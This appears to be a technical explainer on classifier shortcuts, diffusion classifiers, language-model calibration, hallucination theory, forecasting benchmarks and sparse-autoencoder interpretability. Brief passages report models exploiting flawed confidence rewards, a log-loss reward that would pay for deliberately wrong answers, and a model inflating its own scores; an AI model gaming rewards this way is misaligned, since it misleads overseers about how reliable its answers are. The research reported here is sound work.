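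Because the features are independent within each class, linear discriminant analysis with unlimited data weights each one by

(difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

With σ = 0.15, the core feature gets a weight of 2/0.0225, about 89. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its class averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, about 4.4. A misleading shortcut then almost never changes the answer. In the experiment, linear discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples. Logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples, and also used noise features that happened to match the training labels.

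The result reverses when the core feature is less reliable. With σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight falls to 5.6, close to the shortcut's 4.4, and linear discriminant analysis correctly classifies only 63% of the cases with a misleading shortcut. The best possible classifier would give the shortcut a weight of log 9, or 2.2, and get 84% of them right. Linear discriminant analysis gives the shortcut twice that weight because it models a two-valued feature as Gaussian, which is again misspecification. In Li and colleagues' experiment with σ = 0.6, it did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and misleading cases.

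The result also depended on how much the noise features varied. When they varied a lot, logistic regression overfitted them, and the generative classifier did better on both ordinary and shifted data. When they varied little, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression was usually better on ordinary data and the generative classifier was usually better under shift, as on CelebA and CivilComments. Engineers don't know in advance which of these cases a real dataset will match.

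### Explanations and uncertainty for medical images

In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) claim that explainability and uncertainty estimates come "for free". They used chest X-rays that showed either pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or no disease, and photographs of skin lesions with or without melanoma. Half of the images in each dataset showed the disease.

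| Model | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| Swin-B, a discriminative transformer | 86.1% | 95.9% |
| Diffusion transformer | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| Diffusion U-Net | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, not fine-tuned | 48.8% | 39.7% |

Favero and colleagues call the diffusion classifiers competitive, which is fair for the skin lesions. But on the X-rays, the best of them misclassified 13.9% of cases, compared with 8.4% for the ResNet-50. The public image generator Stable Diffusion was useless until they fine-tuned it on medical images.

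A diffusion classifier can explain a decision by adding noise to an image and restoring it under the opposite label. For an X-ray with an effusion, the restored image shows what the same chest might look like without one. Subtracting one image from the other highlights the regions that changed. In the published examples, the fluid recedes and a melanoma changes colour. A doctor could notice from such a picture that the model associates a disease with something irrelevant, such as a hospital's marking on the film.

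However, these pictures may not show what decided the classification. To make them clear, Favero and colleagues use guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the label makes to the model's prediction by a factor of 8.5. The classifier does not use guidance, and Chen and colleagues found that adding it makes generative classifiers less accurate. Li and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same problem. If someone alters a generative classifier so that 99% of its output is pictures of bicycles, whatever the label, it will still classify every image as it did before, provided the classes are equally common.

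Heavy noise produces large errors that can dominate the average, so Favero and colleagues let each of 501 noise samples vote for the label with the smaller error. Voting improved accuracy, and it also gives an uncertainty estimate, because they treat an image as uncertain if the votes are evenly split. But the share of votes is not a posterior probability. If 300 of the 501 samples favour effusion, the share is 60%, yet 95% of the patients with that share might have an effusion.

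Discarding the most uncertain 45% of images raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion from 94.8% to 100% on skin lesions and from 85% to 95% on X-rays. The 460 discarded skin lesion images included all of the roughly 53 that the model had misclassified, along with about 400 that it had classified correctly. A hospital could rank images by uncertainty to decide which ones a doctor should check first.

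The test depends only on the order of the cases, so it does not measure calibration. A classifier that was 51% confident in every hard case and 52% confident in every easy one could pass it perfectly. An ordinary network's confidence can also rank cases, so showing that the diffusion model has an advantage would require running the same test on the ResNet. The estimate also takes computing time, since classifying one image takes 3.72 seconds on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip.

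### Direct measurements of calibration

Clark and Jaini measured Imagen's calibration on CIFAR-100. They turned the average errors into probabilities with Bayes' rule and applied temperature scaling, but the probabilities were still poorly calibrated. They attribute this to noise in the estimated errors, which a single temperature cannot remove.

Ignoring the size of a diffusion classifier's errors gave better results. The classifier drops a label as soon as that label does significantly worse than the best one, so an easy image needs fewer runs of the model than a hard one. The number of runs, converted to a probability with Platt scaling, was fairly well calibrated. A diffusion classifier can therefore provide usable confidence estimates, but this method needs labelled examples to fit the scaling, just as recalibrating a discriminative network does.

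Diffusion models for text have a similar problem. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) warns that their raw log-odds are not calibrated probabilities and fits a temperature on 200 labelled examples. Kumar asks the model a yes-or-no question about a document instead of computing the document's likelihood, so the method is not a generative classifier. The best evidence that generative training improves an image classifier's calibration is still the normalizing flow of Mackowiak and colleagues, which became less overconfident but also less accurate.

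### Object size and background

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts that diffusion classifiers take. It compares Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a caption match. Both use the same text encoder, so differences between them are unlikely to come from how they process the captions.

One test checked whether each model connects a property to the right object. A model shown a red strawberry beside a yellow banana may choose the caption "a yellow strawberry and another object" because the banana is yellow. With fruit in its natural colours, the diffusion classifier made this mistake 64% of the time and OpenCLIP 87%. The diffusion classifier also chose the correct colour more often, 21% of the time against 11%. With oddly coloured fruit, such as purple bananas, the two performed about equally.

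The diffusion classifier also made fewer such mistakes with shape, temperature and several other properties. Fathi and colleagues conclude that it is better at connecting properties to objects in every category, but their figures for materials do not support this. It chose the other object's material in 16% of cases, compared with 45% for OpenCLIP, but it chose the correct material in only 8%, compared with 26%. It was also much worse at recognising the material of a single object, so it seems to have avoided the mistake partly by failing to recognise either material.

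Object size caused more trouble. In another test, each model chose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. When the changed object was the largest in the picture and the correct caption named it first, the diffusion classifier was right 95% of the time and OpenCLIP almost always. When the changed object was smaller and the correct caption named the largest object last, accuracy fell to 59% for the diffusion classifier, not far above chance, and to 77% for OpenCLIP.

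This happens because the classifier adds up errors over the whole image. Suppose the wrong caption raises the error by 0.015 at each of the 2,000 pixels of a small cup, a total of 30. If it also lowers the error by 0.001 at each of the 40,000 pixels of a large fork, a total of 40, its overall error is 10 lower than the correct caption's, and the classifier chooses it. Further analysis by Fathi and colleagues suggested that the cause was the size of the objects rather than the order of the words. Clark and Jaini had noticed something similar in Imagen, which often gave an object the colour of a larger one beside it.

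Changing the background had a similar effect. The table shows accuracy on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated to suit the object | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 15 to 19 points when the background conflicted with the object, while OpenCLIP lost 6 to 7. Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's score by 10 points and barely changed OpenCLIP's. Fathi and colleagues saw the same tendencies in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture and training objective.

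This comparison differs from the one behind the Waterbirds result, which it seems to contradict. Li and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on the same labelled birds, whereas Fathi and colleagues compared two ready-made models that had learned from captions. A generative model is also supposed to use the background. If 90% of waterbirds appear over water and 90% of other birds over land, then under an exact posterior, seeing water multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 9. This is a mistake only when those proportions change.

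Diffusion classifiers don't avoid every shortcut, but they do seem to resist a well-known one, relying on texture. Clark and Jaini tested them on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Imagen identified the shape in 84% of cases and Stable Diffusion in 73%, compared with 52% for CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based.

### Better pictures, worse labels

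Chen and colleagues tested whether better image generators make better classifiers, using visual autoregressive models. These models represent an image as a series of token grids, from coarse to fine, and predict each grid from the coarser ones. They compute the likelihood of an image's tokens in a single pass per class. With some improvements, one such model came within one percentage point of the diffusion classifier's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes while using 89 times less computation.

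They then classified the same photographs with larger versions of the basic model. The table also gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better).

| Model, smallest to largest | FID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| d16 | 12.00 | 83.3% |
| d20 | 8.48 | 80.8% |
| d24 | 6.20 | 75.7% |
| d30 | 5.26 | 65.0% |

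As the images improved, accuracy fell by 18 points. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger model is better at predicting the fine grids from the coarse ones, even when given the wrong label. The label then affects the likelihood less, and the model confuses similar classes such as hens and cocks. Fine-tuning the models to make more use of the label raised the largest model's accuracy only to 71.6%.

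The quality of a generative model's images is a poor guide to how well it classifies. Li and colleagues found that larger generative models were more accurate on FMoW and CivilComments, but a larger one did worse at the new hospital in Camelyon. During training on CelebA, accuracy rose as the model's denoising error fell, and had already reached 90% while the generated faces still had obvious flaws.

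The visual autoregressive model has other advantages. When Chen and colleagues taught a ResNet-50 five classes and then five more, it forgot the first five completely. Two generative models, each trained on five of the classes, scored 72% on the first five and 82% on the rest when combined. The likelihoods also provide maps of which tokens favour one label over another. These maps identified the important tokens less well than LIME, a general method for explaining any classifier, on the basic model, but slightly better after fine-tuning.

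But the improved autoregressive model did not share the diffusion classifier's robustness. On sketches of ImageNet objects, it scored 34.0%, while the diffusion classifier scored 53.7% and the ResNet-50 45.5%. On several other shifted datasets, discriminative models beat both generative ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the diffusion classifier's advantage on sketches comes from training to remove noise rather than from modelling the image itself. Such training cannot fully explain robustness to shortcuts, because the generative classifier that did better on the worst group in CivilComments was autoregressive and was not trained to remove noise.

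## Calibration of large language models

Large language models are the strongest test of the claim that calibration requires designed latent variables, because they are generative but are also flexible networks with no designed latent structure. If their probabilities match how often they are right, the claim is false.

The calibration of a large language model can refer to any of three measures of its confidence. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. If the question has lettered options, the model gives each letter a probability as the next token, perhaps 0.7 for the letter beside "Canberra". If the model answers freely, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different texts with the same meaning, so researchers sample many answers and count how many share each meaning. If 35 of 50 answers mean Canberra, the model's probability for that meaning is 0.7. The model can also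 state its confidence in words, such as "I am 90% sure". These three numbers can differ, and a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

### Multiple-choice questions before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) examined four Anthropic base models, which had learned only to predict text and had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models lettered multiple-choice questions from several collections, including MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. They then compared the next-token probability of each answer letter with how often answers given that probability were correct.

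The largest models were well calibrated, even on difficult logic questions and on questions designed to invite common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, even after 20 examples. It was worse at recognising that all the concrete options were wrong than at comparing them with one another.

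The models did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. They could also evaluate their own answers this way, and their probabilities were reasonably calibrated when the prompt contained 20 examples. Without examples, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. GPT-4's post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer. On a subset of MMLU, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match significantly worse. The average score across a range of exams hardly changed, from 73.7% before RLHF to 74.0% after.

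GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration of their own RLHF model with temperature scaling. The same temperature of 2.5, which lowers a probability of 99% between two options to 86%, worked on three different tests. Post-training had therefore made the model's probabilities too extreme in a fairly uniform way. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a single temperature could not correct.

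### Why log loss favours calibration and rewards may not

Błasiok and colleagues proved that a predictor is calibrated exactly when no adjustment applied to its outputs alone would lower a proper loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to the meanings of a language model's answers. Suppose a model gives its most probable answer a probability of 70% on each of a group of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the average log loss per question by about 0.023 nats. Pretraining minimises log loss, so one might expect it to make this correction.

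The difficulty is that a language model has no single output for the probability of an answer's meaning. It has to make the adjustment one token at a time, starting with the first. If 70% of its answers mean Canberra, lowering this to 60% requires the following changes:

- The first token "Canberra" always leads to that answer, so its probability must be multiplied by 0.6/0.7, or 0.86.
- The first token "Sydney" never leads to it, so its probability must be multiplied by 0.4/0.3, or 1.33.
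- The first token "It" leads to Canberra 70% of the time, so its probability stays the same, and the model must make the adjustment later in the sentence.

To do this, the model has to predict how likely it is to end up with each answer before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that if the network can already make those predictions, a small addition to it can make the adjustment. They assume, but have not proved, that pretraining finds such easy improvements.

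Training for correct answers has a different optimum. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives the first answer with probability a, and otherwise gives the second, earns an average reward of

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

The expected reward is highest when a = 1, so the model should always give the first answer. Repeated sampling would then suggest 100% confidence, although the answer is right only 60% of the time. Log loss would be lowest at a = 0.6. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise is not a proper scoring rule, and that training with it is therefore likely to produce overconfidence.

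The trained model may still contain the information that the second answer has a 40% chance of being right. But how often the model gives an answer no longer shows how likely that answer is to be right.

### When calibration over meanings emerges

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these ideas in more than 650 experiments with four families of models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers to each question. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. Where necessary, another language model grouped differently worded answers by meaning.

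Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This held even on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. It also held for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but small models may have had more trouble with that format.

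Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The clearest evidence about the cause comes from three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were both trained to minimise log loss, and both were fairly well calibrated. The third version was fine-tuned and then trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, and it was significantly miscalibrated.

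Step-by-step reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on mathematics problems, even base models. A model that needs several steps to find an answer usually cannot predict that answer in advance, so the argument for calibration no longer applies. Base models became underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 60%. When this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% but confidence is far lower.

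To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained small additions to Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of the models' own final answers from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions were easy to predict were also better calibrated. The test did not require the correct answers, so it could help predict where a base model's probabilities are reliable before anyone checks them.

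Fine-tuning with log loss can also restore a model's calibration after reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned this way, reached an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034 on seven benchmarks. The training data covered the same seven tasks, so the result does not show that the improvement would carry over to new ones. More reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that fine-tuning on a particular subject greatly reduced overconfidence in wrong answers, but slightly increased overconfidence in right ones.

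A single measurement may not be enough for models that reason at length. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence before, during and after reasoning because each has a different use. Confidence before reasoning helps to estimate how hard a question is, confidence during reasoning helps to decide when to stop, and confidence after reasoning helps to combine several answers.

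Conversation also distorts models' confidence. The review *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user provides the same answer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

If rewards for correctness cause overconfidence, an obvious remedy is to reward accurate confidence too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, give an answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward in their method, called RLCR, is

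reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the squared error, also called the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. With p = 0.6, stating 60% confidence earns an average of 0.36, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

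Some proper scoring rules fail here. With log loss in place of squared error, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, even when the model states its confidence accurately. The model would earn more, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models learn to exploit flawed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

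Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from HotpotQA that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They also tested the models on six other datasets without further training. The calibration errors in the table are for confidence that the model states in words, except in the third row, where a separately trained model estimates the chance that each answer is right.

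| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence after ordinary reinforcement learning did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. Its accuracy was 63% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, the same ECE it would have had if it had reported 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR, which adds a calibration reward, almost eliminated this error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On mathematics problems, the ECE was 0.26 with ordinary training and 0.10 with RLCR.

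The base model was also badly calibrated, although Nakkiran and colleagues found Qwen2.5 base models well calibrated over repeated direct answers. Pretraining does little to teach a model to connect the words "90% sure" with how often it will be right. Training for stated confidence therefore has to build that connection. In the RLCR model, the connection carried over only partly to unfamiliar datasets, where the ECE was still 0.21.

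Other methods apply scoring rules differently. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model with a squared-error loss on its stated confidence, and proves that this loss is lowest when the model always chooses the available confidence level closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a reward similar to RLCR's that also takes into account the confidence expressed during the reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the right option is known, because training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without sampling noise.

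A model can also earn a reward for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a calibrated language model must state some falsehoods, or "hallucinate", even if everything in its training data is true. The theorem is about arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

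Suppose a model learns from a million posts, each stating one true fact about someone's lunch, and 200,000 of them state a fact that appears in no other post. If someone removed one post at random, there would be a 20% chance that its fact was missing from the rest. The share of posts whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the share of future posts that will state facts the model has not seen. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

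A calibrated model has to reflect this, so about 20% of the posts it generates should state facts that were not in its training data. But the data contain no evidence about which unseen lunches really happened, and there are far more false possibilities than true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

With n training documents, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that

falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

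If there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact, a perfectly calibrated model in the example must generate falsehoods at least about 19% of the time (0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007). A model could avoid falsehoods by repeating only facts from its training data, but it would then assign those facts 100% of the probability, when they make up only 80% of new posts. Its miscalibration would be 0.2, so the bound would no longer require any falsehoods.

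The theorem assumes that each document states at most one such fact, and that the training data make no unseen statement look more likely than another. *Innovation* (2026) considers a weaker version of the second assumption, in which all unseen statements are equally likely to be true but some may appear in future text much more often than others. The third term in the bound then has to be multiplied by the number of documents. In the example, this would raise the term from 0.0003 to 300 and make the bound uninformative.

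The theorem also does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala note that most published articles are mentioned repeatedly, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. When models do invent them, there must be another cause, such as limited capacity.

A calibrated model can still state falsehoods, because a reader usually sees only one sampled answer. A model with no information about someone's birthday might reasonably give each date a probability of 1/365. It produces a falsehood when it picks one date and states it without the probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Each answer looked confident on its own, but the disagreement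 between them revealed the uncertainty.

Their paper extends the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It also explains why falsehoods are avoidable, using the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program would make no false statements, but it would be a poor model of the text it learned from. Post-training could make a language model behave more like this program, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that reducing falsehoods may require losing some calibration on ordinary text.

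Kalai and colleagues argue that current grading discourages models from admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

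*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so the model should decline. An answer with a 95% chance of being right is worth half a point on average, so the model should give it. The best choice therefore depends on the model's confidence, but the score tests only whether that confidence is above the threshold, not whether it is accurate.

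### Unfamiliar questions and current models

Those who favour flexible networks can cite base models as evidence that good calibration does not require designed latent variables. Defenders of structured models can answer that most people use post-trained models, and that reliable confidence matters most on unfamiliar questions. Most people do use post-trained models, but the fault in those models lies in the training objective rather than in a lack of latent variables, and RLCR improved calibration without adding any. Structured models do not avoid the problem either. Karwowski and colleagues rewarded a language model for writing high-likelihood probabilistic programs, and it learned to inflate its scores. Pairing a language model with an inference engine protects the calculation from such training, but the assumptions still come from the language model.

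The concern about unfamiliar questions has stronger support. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, but on other tasks they were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low.

On arithmetic, the model ranked a problem it could solve above one it could not 93% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned were inaccurate, with an average squared error of 0.194. Training on arithmetic as well cut this error to 0.042. On a story-completion task, the error was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would give, and it fell to 0.108 after training on all the tasks.

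Models also look poorly calibrated in recent measurements on very hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), which summarizes results on the benchmark of the same name, reports calibration errors of 50% to 90% on 2,500 expert-level questions. The models often expressed high confidence in wrong answers. But the creators built the exam to defeat the models available at the time, and choosing questions that a model gets wrong makes it look overconfident even if it is well calibrated on questions in general. The results show that stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness on such questions, but they exaggerate how poor it is in ordinary use.

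Higher accuracy also limits how large the calibration error can be. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the exam, so it would have had a calibration error of 97 points if it had always claimed 100% confidence. Claude Fable 5 later scored 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even though it refused 9% of the questions. A model with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 47 points on average. Newer models can therefore have lower calibration errors without being better at recognising their mistakes.

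In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination, a problem related to calibration, as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of honesty and reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. But a model can make fewer false statements by learning more facts or by declining more questions, so a lower hallucination rate does not show that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

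Forecasting is a fairer test of stated probabilities, because the answers do not exist yet and so cannot be in the training data. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and generates others from databases of economic and other statistics. Its scores are based on squared error, which reflects both calibration and how informative the forecasts are. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

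In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had an error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017. It reported errors of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 tested a year later.

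The most recent of these analyses, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, finds no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several leading AI systems and the superforecasters (p = 0.41 for Cassi AI's system). This does not show that they are equally accurate, because the uncertainty is large and the results may change as more events are decided.

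Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI models match them. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was still ahead in April. On market questions, the best AI had an error of 0.059, compared with 0.039 for the superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters also beat teams of the best bots in four quarterly contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, although the difference in one quarter was not statistically significant.

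Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A model that copies well-calibrated prices will be well calibrated too, but the traders will have estimated the probabilities. Copying prices cannot explain a model's performance on the questions generated from databases, which have no market price.

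## Reading and steering large language models

Base language models can be well calibrated without designed latent variables, so the case for designing such variables has to rest on inspection and control. Those who favour flexible networks reply that people can first train a network for performance alone, then find meaningful parts inside it that a user can adjust.

Individual neurons are poor candidates for such parts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single neuron typically does several unrelated jobs, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. At every token, each layer of the model produces an activation, a list of thousands of numbers. The extra concepts can fit if each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and only a few concepts occur at once. A space with thousands of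 dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere with each other very little.

### Fitting a latent-variable model to activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The method has four steps:

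1. The researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations x at one layer, in this case the middle one.
2. An encoder computes a strength for each of many features, fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ). There are far more features than numbers in x, and most get a strength of zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
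4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where each direction has length 1.

The first term of the loss measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for bridges, (0, 1) for San Francisco and (0.6, 0.8) for the Golden Gate Bridge. It can reconstruct the activation exactly from the first two directions, with strengths of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a strength of 5. Using the third alone gives a lower penalty, because the total strength is 5 instead of 7.

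Olshausen and Field used the same idea in 1996 to describe small patches of photographs. They modeled each patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns, with most of the weights near zero. The patterns were short, oriented edges, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

Sparse coding of this kind is a generative model. Suppose each strength follows an exponential distribution with rate r, independently of the others, and the activation is the weighted sum of directions plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Then

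−log P(x, f) = ‖x − x̂‖² / (2σ²) + r Σ fᵢ + constant

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the autoencoder's loss, with λ = 2σ²r. The strengths with the lowest loss are therefore the most probable values of the latent variables. The encoder approximates them by amortised inference. It outputs a single best guess instead of a posterior, so the user does not learn how uncertain each strength is.

The preference for sparsity also helps with the rotation problem that made the size and brightness of a dot impossible to separate. If a dot differs from the average only in size, by 1, the absolute values of the original variables sum to 1. The rotated variables are 0.71 and −0.71, and their absolute values sum to 1.41. A sparse prior therefore favors the original variables, while a Gaussian prior gives both descriptions the same probability. This works if real causes mostly vary a few at a time. The researchers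 assume only this about the structure and use training to find the causes.

### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features. About 65% of them never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and those features together explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

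People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues checked the names of four features that they had picked because they were easy to interpret. They had Claude 3 Opus score how well each feature's description fitted about 1,000 of the texts that activated it. The descriptions fitted well where the feature was strongly active and less well where it was weakly active.

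The reverse question, whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present, proved harder to measure. In the example with three directions, once the autoencoder has a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature for bridges can stay at zero on a text about that bridge, so a monitor that checked only the feature for bridges would miss the text.

Changing a feature and watching the output is a stronger test of whether its name is right. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When researchers gave the model correct code and set the feature to three times its maximum, the model produced a false error message. When they gave it code with a bug and set the feature far below zero, it produced the output that the correct code would have given. The paper also describes a feature for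 addition. With this feature set to five times its maximum, the model was given a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and it output 3 with an explanation that the function returns the sum.

### Tracing an answer through the layers

Such experiments show that a feature affects the output, but not through which intermediate steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace these steps. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes the information at each token. The team trained a set of sparse features to reproduce what the feedforward parts compute, then replaced those parts with the features. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones and draw the result as a graph.

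Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model could have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin or identified Texas first. The graph showed both a direct connection and a path through Texas. To test the second path in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model then output "Sacramento".

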